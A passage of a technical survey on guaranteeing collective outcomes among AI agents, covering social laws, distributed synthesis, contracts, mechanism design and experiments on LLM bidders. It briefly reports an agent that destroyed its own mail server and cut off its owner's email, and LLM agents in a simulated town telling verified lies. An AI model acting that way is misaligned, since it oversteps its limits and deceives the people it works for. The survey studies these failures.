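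Take the toy fishery with two agents, a full lake and no limit on catches. If the goal is only that the lake never empties, a ban on all fishing is effective. To exclude that solution, the designer can require that each agent be able to catch 20 tonnes every month:

⟨⟨⟩⟩ G (stock > 0) and ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G (catch₁ ≥ 20) and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ G (catch₂ ≥ 20)

The empty brackets mean "whatever the agents do". Capping each agent at 25 tonnes satisfies this formula, but so does capping both at 20, or one at 20 and the other at 30. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, suggest choosing a law that restricts the agents as little as possible. This criterion excludes 20 tonnes each, since both caps could be higher. It allows both the equal and the unequal split of 50 tonnes, because raising any cap in either would eventually let the agents empty the lake. The designer has to decide separately whether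 the split should be fair.

Sometimes no law is effective. If both agents must be able to catch 30 tonnes a month, no set of bans will help, because the fish stock grows by at most 50 tonnes a month. The LLM agents that wrote their own laws in a version of GovSim faced a similar problem when the lake was too small to feed all five, so limiting catches alone could not have kept everyone alive.

All these guarantees assume that agents obey the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when agents have different designers, some agents may find it irrational to follow a law. A runtime guard can block banned actions, and incentives may lead agents to avoid them.

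### Computing a separate program for each agent

Social laws leave planning to the agents. A more ambitious approach, distributed synthesis, computes each agent's entire program from the global specification. In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) studied connected processors whose joint behaviour must satisfy a temporal logic formula for every possible input. They proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether suitable programs exist.

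Two programs with separate private inputs are enough to make the problem undecidable. Finkbeiner and Schewe prove this in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* using a Turing machine. The environment sends each program a private start signal, and the program must then print the machine's computation step by step. Whenever one program is printing the step that follows the other's, the specification requires their next outputs to be consecutive steps too. Because neither program can observe when the other started, either could be one step ahead at any time, so both must print the true computation. The specification also requires that both eventually keep printing the halting symbol. Programs with finite memory can meet these requirements if and only if the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts.

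The search for a social law avoids this difficulty because a finite model allows only finitely many combinations of bans. In synthesis, the candidate programs can be of any size, so there are infinitely many of them.

Finkbeiner and Schewe also show that synthesis is undecidable exactly when the arrangement of programs contains an "information fork", meaning that two of the programs still to be found each receive information from the environment that the other cannot fully work out. Two agents that hold private conversations with different users would form such a fork. The fork disappears if one agent can read everything the other receives, or if the designer fixes one agent's program in advance. Without a fork, an algorithm can find the remaining programs or show that none exist, although each additional program can add another exponential to the running time.

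Synthesis produces finite-state programs, so it could supply the guards for LLM agents but not the agents themselves. The same limit would apply to guards that see different information.

### Contracts between two agents

Even if no algorithm can divide a global goal among the agents, a designer can propose a division and check it. One way is to use assume-guarantee contracts like ContrAgent's, in which each agent's guarantee depends on an assumption about the others. The designer checks that each agent satisfies its own contract and that the contracts together imply the goal. Neither check requires modeling all the agents' inner workings at once.

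In the fishery with two agents, each could have a contract to take at most 25 tonnes this month if the other has taken at most 25 in every earlier month. In the first month there are no earlier catches, so both assumptions are true and both agents take at most 25. Both assumptions are then true in the second month, and the same argument applies to every later month. Together the agents never take more than 50 tonnes in a month, so a full lake stays full. The proof still holds if the designer replaces either agent with another that meets the same contract.

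The phrase "in every earlier month" is essential, because contracts about catches in the same month would fail as they did for the six fishers, whose assumptions were all false at once. Liveness properties can fail in a similar way. If two agents each promise to stop fishing eventually provided the other does, both keep their promises even if neither ever stops.

An unconditional cap of 25 tonnes would be simpler and give the same guarantee. The contract may be easier to accept, because an agent does not have to hold back while the other overfishes. But a single excessive catch releases the other agent from its promise forever.

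ContrAgent can make one LLM agent keep its side of such a contract, but the designer still has to prove that the contracts together protect the lake.

### Good local goals, bad joint behaviour

Designers who train agents usually give them rewards and observations instead of explicit rules. In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) call behaviour emergent when every agent meets its local specification but the system fails the global one. They trace the failure to the step where a designer splits the global goal into individual goals, which may leave out how the agents affect each other. Training can add further error because agents often learn to meet their local goals only approximately.

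They demonstrate this in two small grid worlds. In one, two agents should collect a set of coins in as few steps as possible, and each heads for the nearest coin. One agent can follow the other from coin to coin, always arriving too late to collect anything. In the other world, each agent has to pass through the same doorway to reach a target in the opposite room. Both are equally far from the doorway, so they arrive together and block each other until the run ends after 30 steps.

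The researchers tested agents that plan routes and agents that learn by trial and error. For the planners, they changed the penalty for moving through different parts of the grid so that the two agents preferred different routes. For the learners, they changed the observations so that a coin counted as farther away if the other agent was in the way, and an extra target sent one agent on a detour before it reached the doorway. Across 20 random arrangements of coins, these changes saved at least four steps on average. At the doorway, both agents now reached their targets, in 13 steps for the learners and an average of 16.8 for the planners.

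However, the researchers designed each remedy by hand after seeing the failure, and the changes for the doorway depend on that particular map. Training for the doorway succeeded in only six of ten attempts. The new way of measuring distance to the coins works partly because it gives each agent the other's position, which makes the specification less local. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are simple and that real designers may not know the global specification exactly.

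A social law might also have solved the doorway problem. Shoham and Tennenholtz's rule for junctions gives one robot priority when two arrive together, and a similar rule would work at the doorway if the agent without priority had room to step aside.

### Changing the fines while the system runs

A designer who cannot predict whether a rule will achieve its goal can check while the system runs and change the rule. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, tested this on a simulated ring road with 40 or 100 cars and, in some cases, an obstacle. The city's goals are short journey times and few halted cars, and it fines drivers who exceed a speed limit. A program records how often drivers obey the limit and how often the goals are met, then estimates how likely the goals are to be met when drivers obey and when they don't.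 If the goals are met too rarely, the program changes the fine.

Greater compliance with the speed limit did not always improve results. In one scenario, most drivers were cautious and the limit was 3 metres per second. With few cars and an obstacle on the road, the best results required a violation rate between 9% and 17%, so a fine high enough to make everyone obey would not have achieved them.

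Each of four traffic conditions had four possible fines, which gave 256 combinations. The best method estimated how much the violation rate needed to change and found a satisfactory combination in 4.98 steps on average. A method that estimated only whether violations should rise or fall took 14.73 steps. Three searches that ignored the records averaged 92.39 steps, mostly because one of them was very slow, and the fastest of the three took 31.48.

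These results depend on information that an operator of LLM agents would probably lack. The program detects every violation and is given the amount each type of driver is willing to pay to drive fast. "Satisfactory" means only that the probability of success exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each scenario after examining all 256 combinations.

Changing the fine may not be enough if the rule itself is wrong. In an earlier paper, *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, the same researchers had a program revise the rules. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues later noted in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* that the system's objectives may also change over time.

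Revision by trial and error also requires a system that can recover from the errors. A traffic jam clears after the city corrects a bad fine, but in the toy fishery, a fine that is too low for a few months can leave the lake permanently without fish.

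## Which collective outcomes can incentives guarantee?

The operator of the toy fishery can limit the total catch directly instead of searching for the right fine. If the operator issues five permits a month, each for 10 tonnes, and the software rejects any catch without a permit, a lake that starts full recovers every month. Six agents want to fish, and the operator wants to give the permits to the five who value them most. But only the agents know what a permit is worth to them, and if permits are free, each agent has a reason to exaggerate that value.

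Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies such problems. Each agent has private preferences, here the most it would pay for a permit, and sends a report, here a bid. An outcome rule determines from the reports who gets the permits, and a payment rule sets what each agent pays. Economists usually assume that each agent tries to maximise its utility, meaning the value of what it gets minus what it pays.

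### Five permits for six agents

Suppose the six agents value one permit at 10, 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3 credits, and none of them wants a second. The five highest bidders each get a permit, and each pays the sixth-highest bid. If every agent bids its true value, the first five win and pay 3 credits each.

No agent can do better by lying. For any agent, let p be the lowest bid among the other five. The agent wins if it bids more than p, and p is then the sixth-highest bid, so the agent pays p. Its own bid therefore affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If a permit is worth more than p to the agent, it gains by winning, and a truthful bid wins. If a permit is worth less than p, winning would cost more than the permit is worth, and a truthful bid loses.

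For example, the agent with value 5 bids 5, wins at a price of 3, and gains 2 credits. Bidding 4 would give the same result, and bidding 2 would lose. The agent with value 3 could win only by bidding more than 5, and it would then pay 5 credits for something it values at 3.

This proof holds whatever the other agents bid, so truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is always at least as good as any alternative.

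Other mechanisms offer only an equilibrium guarantee, in which each agent's strategy is best if the others follow theirs. If winners paid their own bids, the agent with value 10 would want to bid just enough to win, which depends on the other bids. For an auction of one item, *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard result that n bidders are in equilibrium when each bids (n − 1)/n of its value, or two thirds with three bidders. The formula assumes that values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. An agent with wrong beliefs about the others' values, or about how they bid, may do better with a different bid.

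By the revelation principle, any result that a mechanism achieves in equilibrium, however elaborate the mechanism, can also be achieved by one in which agents report their values and truthful reporting is an equilibrium. The proof adds a computer program to the original mechanism. Each agent reports a value to the program, which then plays the agent's original strategy for that value. If an agent with value 10 could gain by reporting 7, it could also have gained in the original mechanism by acting as if its value were 7, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. The same argument works for dominant strategies.

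To prove that no mechanism can achieve something, it is therefore enough to prove that no truthful mechanism can. The usual proof of this reduction assumes that agents judge risks by expected utility. *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2021) adds a mediator to the mechanism and proves a version for agents who weigh probabilities unevenly, as people often do.

### What protects the lake

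The permit auction guarantees two things. The lake never empties, because only five permits exist and the software enforces them. Inverso and colleagues call this a core property, and it would hold even if the agents bid at random. The permits also go to the agents who value them most, but only if the agents bid sensibly.

For example, if the agent that values a permit at 10 credits mistakenly bids 2, its permit goes to the agent that values one at 3. The total value of the permits to their holders falls from 38 credits to 31, but the lake is just as safe.

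### A second bid under another name

Now suppose the first agent also wants a second permit, worth 4 credits to it, and bids for it under another name. If it bids honestly, the seven bids are 10, 9, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The same five bids win, but the sixth-highest is now 4, so the price rises from 3 to 4. The agent's second bid wins nothing and makes its first permit cost one credit more. It would do better to bid 3 or less for the second permit, so honest bidding is no longer its best strategy.

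In this case the permits still go to the right agents. But if the second permit were worth 5.5 to the first agent, that agent should get it instead of the agent with value 5. If the first agent bid honestly, it would win two permits at 5 credits each and gain 15.5 − 10 = 5.5 credits. If it bid for only one, it would gain 10 − 3 = 7. It would therefore not bid for the second permit, which would go to an agent who values it less.

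The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism solves this problem if the operator knows which bids belong to the same agent. It picks the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss it causes the others by taking part. When each agent wants one permit, this is the same as the auction above. When the first agent openly bids 10 and 4, only the agent with value 3 loses a permit because of it, so the first agent pays 3. The other four winners pay 4 each. Placing the second bid under a false name would raise the first agent's price, so it has no reason to do so.

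An agent can still gain by bidding under false names in VCG when some bidder values permits more together than apart. Suppose two permits are for sale and one agent has a large boat, so the pair is worth 8 credits to it and a single permit is worth nothing. A second agent values its first permit at 6 and its second at 5. If the second agent bids under one name, it wins both permits and pays 8, the value its rival loses. If it instead bids 6 under one name and 5 under another, it still wins both. The name that bid 6 pays 3, because the other bidders would get 8 credits of value without that bid and get 5 with it. The name that bid 5 pays 2 by the same calculation, so the agent pays 5 credits in total instead of 8.

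Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved in 2004 that if bidders can value bundles of goods in any way and nobody may lose by taking part, no auction can always be efficient and make it optimal to bid truthfully under a single name. They also found conditions under which VCG is safe from bidding under several names. Identical permits meet these conditions when each additional permit is worth less to its buyer than the last.

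False names matter most when identities are easy to create. An operator who creates every agent in a town can give each one a single account, but in an open system, someone may be able to enter ten copies of an agent as easily as one.

Agents can still bribe each other when identities are checked. The five winners pay 15 credits in total because the sixth agent bids 3. If they give that agent 1 credit to bid zero, the permits cost nothing, and all six agents are better off. A dominant strategy ensures only that no agent gains by deviating alone. Blockchains, where identities cost almost nothing, are exposed to both fake identities and bribes. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Tim Roughgarden required a fee mechanism for blockchain transactions to be incentive compatible for users and for those who assemble the blocks, and to resist private deals. He showed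 that a design used by Ethereum, which destroys part of each fee, meets these requirements except when demand is rising sharply.

### Combinations that no mechanism achieves

Several theorems limit how well any mechanism can distribute permits and money. These results don't put the lake at risk, because capping the number of permits protects it.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that use neither payments nor chance. If at least three outcomes can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only such rules that always make honesty a dominant strategy are dictatorships, in which one voter's favourite always wins. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that truthfulness in mechanisms such as the single-item auction is therefore a narrower guarantee than it may seem.

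This theorem does not apply under some restrictions on the voters' preferences. Suppose five agents vote on a total catch, and each prefers totals closer to its favourite. If their favourites are 20, 30, 40, 45 and 50 tonnes and the median report wins, the result is 40. The agent who prefers 20 cannot lower the result by reporting zero, and reporting more than 40 could only raise it. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes the same solution for choosing where to build a shared facility, where using the median report gives agents no incentive to lie and produces an optimal location.

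A truthful auction with payments can be efficient, but the payments may leave a surplus or deficit. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that if agents may have any values, no mechanism can always choose the efficient outcome, make truth a dominant strategy and have payments that sum to zero. Suppose the operator of the permit auction returns the 15 credits it raises, giving 2.5 to each of the six agents. The agent with value 3 could then gain by bidding 4.9. It would still lose the auction, but the price would rise to 4.9 and its share of the revenue to about 4.1 credits. *Quantifying the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms via Metrics on Payoff Distributions* (2012) also lists budget balance among the goals that can conflict with truthfulness, and proposes measuring how close a mechanism comes to being truthful.

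Reselling permits cannot always correct a bad allocation, as Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983. They considered one seller and one buyer whose private values are independent and come from overlapping ranges. If neither has to trade and nobody else adds money, no mechanism completes every trade that would benefit both, even in equilibrium. When both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 credits, the best mechanism completes a trade only if the buyer's value is at least 2.5 credits higher than the seller's. An agent who values a permit at 5.5 credits could not buy it from one who values it at 5.

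Requiring truthfulness can also make the outcome itself worse. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* reports the 2023 proof of the Nisan–Ronen conjecture, which concerns dividing jobs among n machines when only each machine's owner knows how long the jobs would take on it. In the worst case, even the best deterministic truthful mechanism produces a schedule that takes n times as long as the optimal one.

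### How bad can an equilibrium be?

When agents have no dominant strategy, a designer can sometimes still prove that every equilibrium is reasonably good. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best possible total value to the total value in the worst equilibrium. If it is 2, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible total value.

Some games have no such limit. For example, the capped fishery without permits has one equilibrium in which all six agents can fish forever and another in which they empty the lake.

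In an auction of one permit where the winner pays its own bid, the price of anarchy is at most 2. To see why, suppose the permit is worth 10 to the agent who values it most, and imagine that agent bid 5. If everyone else bids less than 5, the agent wins and gains 5. If someone else bids 5 or more, the seller is already receiving at least 5. Either way, the agent's gain from bidding 5 plus the seller's current revenue is at least 5. In equilibrium, the agent does at least as well as it would by bidding 5, and no agent expects a loss, since it could bid zero. The agents' gains plus the seller's revenue are therefore at least 5 on average, and this sum equals the permit's value to its holder. A more careful version of the proof raises the bound from 50% of the best possible value to about 63%.

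In *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, first published in 2009, Roughgarden identified the general pattern behind such proofs and called it smoothness. His definition uses costs instead of values. A game is smooth if there are constants λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that for any two outcomes s and s*

Σᵢ costᵢ(i switches to s*, others stay at s) ≤ λ × cost(s*) + μ × cost(s)

The left side adds up what each agent would pay if it alone switched to its part in s*. If s is an equilibrium, no agent can lower its cost by switching, so cost(s) is at most the left side. Rearranging gives

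cost(s) ≤ λ / (1 − μ) × cost(s*)

When s* is the best outcome, this bounds the price of anarchy. For drivers choosing among roads whose delays grow linearly with traffic, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 work, so the total delay in equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the minimum.

The proof uses the equilibrium only to conclude that no agent would gain from one particular switch. Agents that learn with low regret nearly meet this condition. An agent has low regret if, over many rounds, no single fixed action would have given it a much better average result against what the others did. The bound therefore also applies, with a small error, to the average over those rounds, even if the agents never reach an equilibrium.

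Low regret is still an assumption about behaviour. Shah and colleagues showed LLM bidders the results of earlier auctions and found no meaningful learning. The argument also requires the agents to play the same game each round, but in the fishery this month's catch determines next month's stock.

### Checking the rules by machine

Properties such as truthfulness can themselves be written as formulas. Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design*, do this in a version of strategy logic, the language in which formulas can refer to strategies by name. They add knowledge operators and let formulas take numerical values between −1 and 1, so that a formula can compare utilities. A strategy s is dominant for agent i if

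for every strategy t of agent i and all strategies of the others: utilityᵢ(t, others) ≤ utilityᵢ(s, others)

To check that a mechanism is truthful, a model checker tests whether honest reporting satisfies this formula for every agent and every combination of private values. If permit values are whole numbers from 0 to 10, six agents have about 1.8 million combinations. Maubert and colleagues also write formulas for efficiency, for budget balance and for the requirement that no agent loses by taking part. Model checking is PSPACE-complete for agents without memory, as it is for LTL.

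The specification has to define what counts as success. Under one definition, a mechanism implements a goal if at least one equilibrium achieves it, even if others don't. In the permit auction, suppose the agent with value 3 bids 20, the agent with value 5 bids zero, and the others bid truthfully. The price is zero, so no winner wants to change its bid. The agent with value 5 doesn't either, because it would have to pay 6 to win. This is an equilibrium in which the wrong agent gets a permit, even though truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. To exclude such cases, a designer can require every equilibrium to achieve the goal, rather than at least one.

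Specifying guarantees that depend on agents' beliefs requires probabilities. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three times at which a guarantee can hold: before agents know their own values, once each knows only its own, and once all values are known. Suppose the operator charges each bidder a small entry fee. An agent that doesn't yet know its value may expect to gain from taking part, but if its value turns out to be the lowest, it pays the fee and gets nothing. The guarantee that agents don't lose by taking part then holds before they know their values but fails once all values are known. Checking such guarantees is decidable for agents without memory, but the known method may need space exponential in the size of the mechanism and triply exponential in the length of the formula.

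A program can also search for a mechanism that meets a specification. Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, in *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms*, note that no algorithm can do this in general. They give one that works when quantities such as prices come from a finite list and either the number of possible actions has a fixed limit or agents take turns. It starts from the highest possible score on the specification and works down until it finds a mechanism that achieves the score.

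*Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (2025) studies auctions that spread through a network of buyers because sellers offer the buyers incentives. Checking whether a formula holds in a finite auction of this kind takes polynomial time, but deciding whether the sellers can reach a given goal through any sequence of incentives is NP-complete.

Proof assistants, programs that check each step of a mathematical proof, are not limited to finitely many values. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) gives the first machine-checked proof that VCG is truthful. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013) proves that every valid set of bids in such an auction leads to exactly one outcome, then generates the auction software from the verified definition. A proof about an auction on paper does not cover errors in the program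 that runs it. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) describes a model checker that took a quarter of a second to verify truthfulness for a single-item auction with any number of bidders, after researchers had simplified the model in two ways.

Finding the best allocation of bundles can take too long, so some auctions use a quick approximation. *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of proofs for the Lean proof assistant, includes an auction that accepts bids greedily, in order of average price per item. The library also contains a checked proof that bidders in this auction who each want one particular bundle should bid truthfully. It does not yet include full proofs of how hard the exact problem is, because those require a reusable theory of computational complexity in Lean.

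### Do language models bid truthfully?

A proof of truthfulness shows that honest bidding is optimal, but an agent may still bid badly. Albayaydh and Zhao tested three LLM bidders whose prompts gave them values such as 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. When Llama 4 Scout had the highest value, it bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one of 30, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

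The permit-like item went to the right bidder in every trial with both models, so an operator who checked only the results would have seen no difference between them. The inaccurate bids were harmless because they all exceeded 65. But a bid of 75 would have lost to a rival who valued the item at 80.

The same study had pairs of agents negotiate over 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces the maximum total value of 400, while splitting both goods equally produces 300, or 75% of the maximum. In free conversation, the pairs that agreed averaged about 76%. With a fixed message format, every pair agreed, and Scout's average rose to about 83%, while the smaller model's stayed close to 76%.

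Albayaydh and Zhao also added software that checked each message against the protocol. It made results more consistent but had little effect on the averages. Such software can reject an offer that breaks the format or a bid disclosed too early, but not an untruthful bid, because the bidder's value is private. In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and only one of 24 trials succeeded. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the strict format and the need for unanimous agreement were too difficult for the small model.

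A larger set of experiments suggests that the way an auction presents its choices matters a great deal. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, gave three bidders random values from $0 to $49 and compared two formats with the same allocation and payment rule. In one, agents submitted sealed bids, and the winner paid the second-highest. In the other, a price rose in small steps, and each agent decided at every step whether to stay or leave. They chose older models that still made enough mistakes to study:

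| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bids | Average bid minus value, rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

In a rising-price auction, an agent doesn't have to think about the others' bids. If an item is worth $30 to it and the price is $20, staying in can't make it worse off than dropping out now, because it can still drop out later and pay nothing. Economists call a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if the worst result of following the honest strategy is always at least as good as the best result of departing from it.

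A short explanation also helped with sealed bids. When Zhu and colleagues told agents that their bid determined whether they won but not what they paid, the average absolute error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. However, the agents didn't repeat this point in any of their 600 written plans, so a plan is a poor guide to whether an explanation has helped an agent.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid their exact values, and so did Claude Sonnet 5 under the standard description. But when the same payment rule was described as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In 145 plans, it mistook the auction for one in which winners pay their own bids, and correctly derived the equilibrium for that auction. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. The proof that honest bidding is optimal holds under both descriptions, so a guarantee about what these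 agents will do has to specify the wording as well as the rule.

Shah and colleagues used published experiments to compare LLMs with people. In sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people mostly bid more than the item is worth to them, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly bid less. GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly in these auctions and in those where winners pay their own bids. But when the price rose step by step, it stated the right strategy but never completed the procedure, so there were no bids to record.

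Pay-your-bid auctions remain difficult for some small models even with help. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gave small reasoning models the estimated chance of winning at each possible bid, so choosing the best bid required only arithmetic. On data from eBay, with a fixed amount of reasoning, wrong answers cost the models 7% to 17% of the profit that calculating the best bid would have earned. For DeepSeek-8B and the Qwen models, more than half of this loss came from choosing the highest bid available.

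In the auction experiments of Shah and colleagues, every agent's prompt included the item's value to that agent and an instruction to maximise its profit. Agents in a town like Emergence World are not given a value for a fishing permit. Anyone checking whether such an agent bids truthfully would first have to establish what a permit is worth to it, and the agent's answer might change with the wording of the question.

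## What happens when agents do things the specification has no words for?

The permit auction protects the lake only because catching is the one way to remove fish, and the software can reject a catch. Suppose the agents invent a tool that moves fish from the lake into private ponds. Moving a fish doesn't count as a catch, so it needs no permit, and the agents can empty the lake without breaking any permit rule.

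Every formula is built from a fixed list of basic predicates. Temporal logic can combine "catch" and "permit" in endless ways, but no combination refers to a private pond, so describing the pond tool requires a predicate that the list lacks. Specifications can also fail in two ways that a longer list would not fix. The list may include a predicate, such as "deceives", that nobody can reliably test for in the log. Or every predicate may have a good test, but the formula may still mean something its author did not intend.

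### Tools that nobody listed

Akkil and colleagues explain that when agents in Emergence World vote for a new tool, an LLM-based administrator checks that code is attached. Another LLM inspects the code for bugs, security flaws and compliance with the platform's conventions, and the administrator then registers the tool. Neither checks whether the town's definition of crime covers what the tool does. That definition lists the tools for punching, stealing and arson. If agents added a tool that emptied a neighbour's account, using it would not raise the crime count.

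This did not happen in the five published runs. The agents registered only two tools, both narrow aids to governance. They used a "phase transition scanner" six times and an audit tool three times. No run lasted longer than 15 days, so missing predicates could still be a problem in longer runs of these towns.

A designer can prepare for unforeseen actions by defining crimes in terms of their effects. "An agent loses credits through another agent's action without agreeing to it" covers any future tool that moves credits. But this definition depends on a list of things worth stealing. If agents start writing each other IOUs, a thief could take an IOU without changing anyone's balance.

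Familiar tools can also have effects that the specification doesn't list. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that tried to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It destroyed its own mail server, which also cut off its owner's email, when it could have asked that person to change a password. The paper compares this to the frame problem in early rule-based AI, where programmers had to write countless rules stating what each action changes and what it leaves alone.

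### Novel to whom?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness through an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the system's product number T after seeing the first t products, and let E stand for the expected value. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

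- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E ℓ(t, T′) > E ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E ℓ(t′, T) < E ℓ(t, T).

Novelty means that an observer who stops learning will always eventually meet something harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the history always helps the observer predict what comes next. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and then has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated random channels, it fails the learnability condition, because past channels give no information about the next one. Whether a system meets these conditions also depends on the observer. A mouse may find a series of aircraft designs novel but cannot learn from them, while an aerospace student can.

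Someone who writes a specification on the first day and never revises it is only partly like the observer who stops learning, because agents can behave unpredictably without the specification needing new words. One of Hughes and colleagues' examples of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, a program that kept finding Go strategies that surprised human experts. Every strategy consisted of legal moves on the same board, so a specification written in terms of stones and positions would have covered them all. A specification of a town may likewise cover every new use that agents find for 120 known tools, but it would need new words if the agents added tools.

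### A goal written for an outdated map

Even if someone notices that the vocabulary is out of date, the old requirements still have to be translated. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies this problem for an agent whose goal is defined in terms of its model of the world. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer be well defined.

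In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. De Blanc looks for translations between the old and new models, in both directions, that make the two agree as closely as possible. For each action, one can translate a state from one model into the other, predict the result there and translate it back. The best translations are those for which these predictions, and the predictions of what the agent will see, differ least from those of the model the state came from.

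A computer search matched the right end of the new corridor to the right end of the old one, so the goal carried over. The new middle place had no clear counterpart and matched the old second and third places with a probability of about one half each. If the rule had been "never stand in the second place", the translated rule would treat the middle place as about half forbidden. A yes-or-no predicate would have become a probability, and someone would have to decide what a guard should do with it.

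De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies to models with finitely many states, assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. A new tool in Emergence World changes which actions an agent can take, so the method in its current form does not cover it.

De Blanc also considers defining the goal entirely by what the agent perceives, since the set of possible perceptions does not change. For a town, this would mean writing rules about log entries, such as "nobody files a complaint of theft". He finds this unsatisfactory because perceptions only stand in for what people care about, and an agent may manipulate them. Agents could meet the rule about complaints by intimidating the victims.

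### Why standard models leave no room for the unforeseen

Economists met the same difficulty in contracts. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) mention a person who has a house built and never considers that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway. This person does not know about the rule and does not know that they don't know. Dekel et al. ask whether the usual mathematical model of knowledge, a set of states plus a rule for what an agent knows in each, can represent such a person.

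It assumes three things about an agent that is unaware of some event E, such as the ban on the driveway. The agent does not know E and does not know that it doesn't know E. It can never know that it is unaware of E in particular. And it is also unaware of being unaware of E. The usual models add that an agent knows anything that is true in every state. These assumptions conflict:

1. Suppose that in some state the agent is unaware of E. Then it is also unaware of the event "I am unaware of E". Call this event N.
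2. Since it is unaware of N, it does not know that it doesn't know N.
3. But no agent ever knows N, so "the agent doesn't know N" is true in every state.
4. The agent must therefore know that it doesn't know N, which contradicts step 2.

So no agent in these models is unaware of anything. This result applies to the usual logics of knowledge for groups of agents. A fisher may not know whether a pond tool exists, but it must have thought of the possibility.

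Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using states to describe both the world and the agent's picture of it. They suggest adding states in which a proposition is neither true nor false because the agent has never considered it. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, dispute the scope of the impossibility result. They distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that standard models can represent two of them. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, avoids the impossibility by slightly weakening one of the axioms and using states that leave some questions open.

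Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, take a different route and attach awareness to formulas. Each state comes with a list of the formulas that each agent is aware of, and an agent explicitly knows a formula only if the formula is on its list and true in every state it considers possible. The logic also allows "there is a formula", so one can write

X₁ (∃x ¬A₁ x)

which means that agent 1 explicitly knows that there is some formula it is not aware of. Their example is a family doctor who sends a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of useful things that the doctor is not, but cannot name them. The price is that no algorithm can decide for every formula whether it is valid in this logic.

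Another flaw in the original version was that, under the usual assumptions, an agent could not be unsure whether its vocabulary was complete. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) fixes this by giving each possible world its own language. The revised version describes the operator of a young town fairly well, since the town's agents may or may not invent something new.

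None of these logics supplies words that the specification lacks. In *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007), players become aware of more moves as a game goes on, but the theorist lists a finite set of moves before it starts. Like the players, the operator of an open-ended town learns of new moves along the way, but can act on the knowledge that their current list is probably incomplete.

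### Words without a test

"Agent 3 never deceives anyone" is a short formula, but it is hard to monitor. In the ordinary sense, deceiving requires at least a belief and an intention, and a log records neither. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) asks what it means to attribute cognitive properties to an artificial agent. The same paper holds that developers can build agents with norms that prevent them from running a red light or lying. Running a red light is easier to monitor than lying because a camera can detect it.

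Akkil and colleagues compared agents' statements with records, which avoided the question of intention. Besides the false claims of poverty, they confirmed three lies about the state of the world: a false denial of a theft, a claim made 37 hours after the town rejected a proposal that it had passed, and an invented agent. This test misses statements that are true but misleading. They also defined blackmail and taking credit for another agent's work as violations but have not yet measured either systematically.

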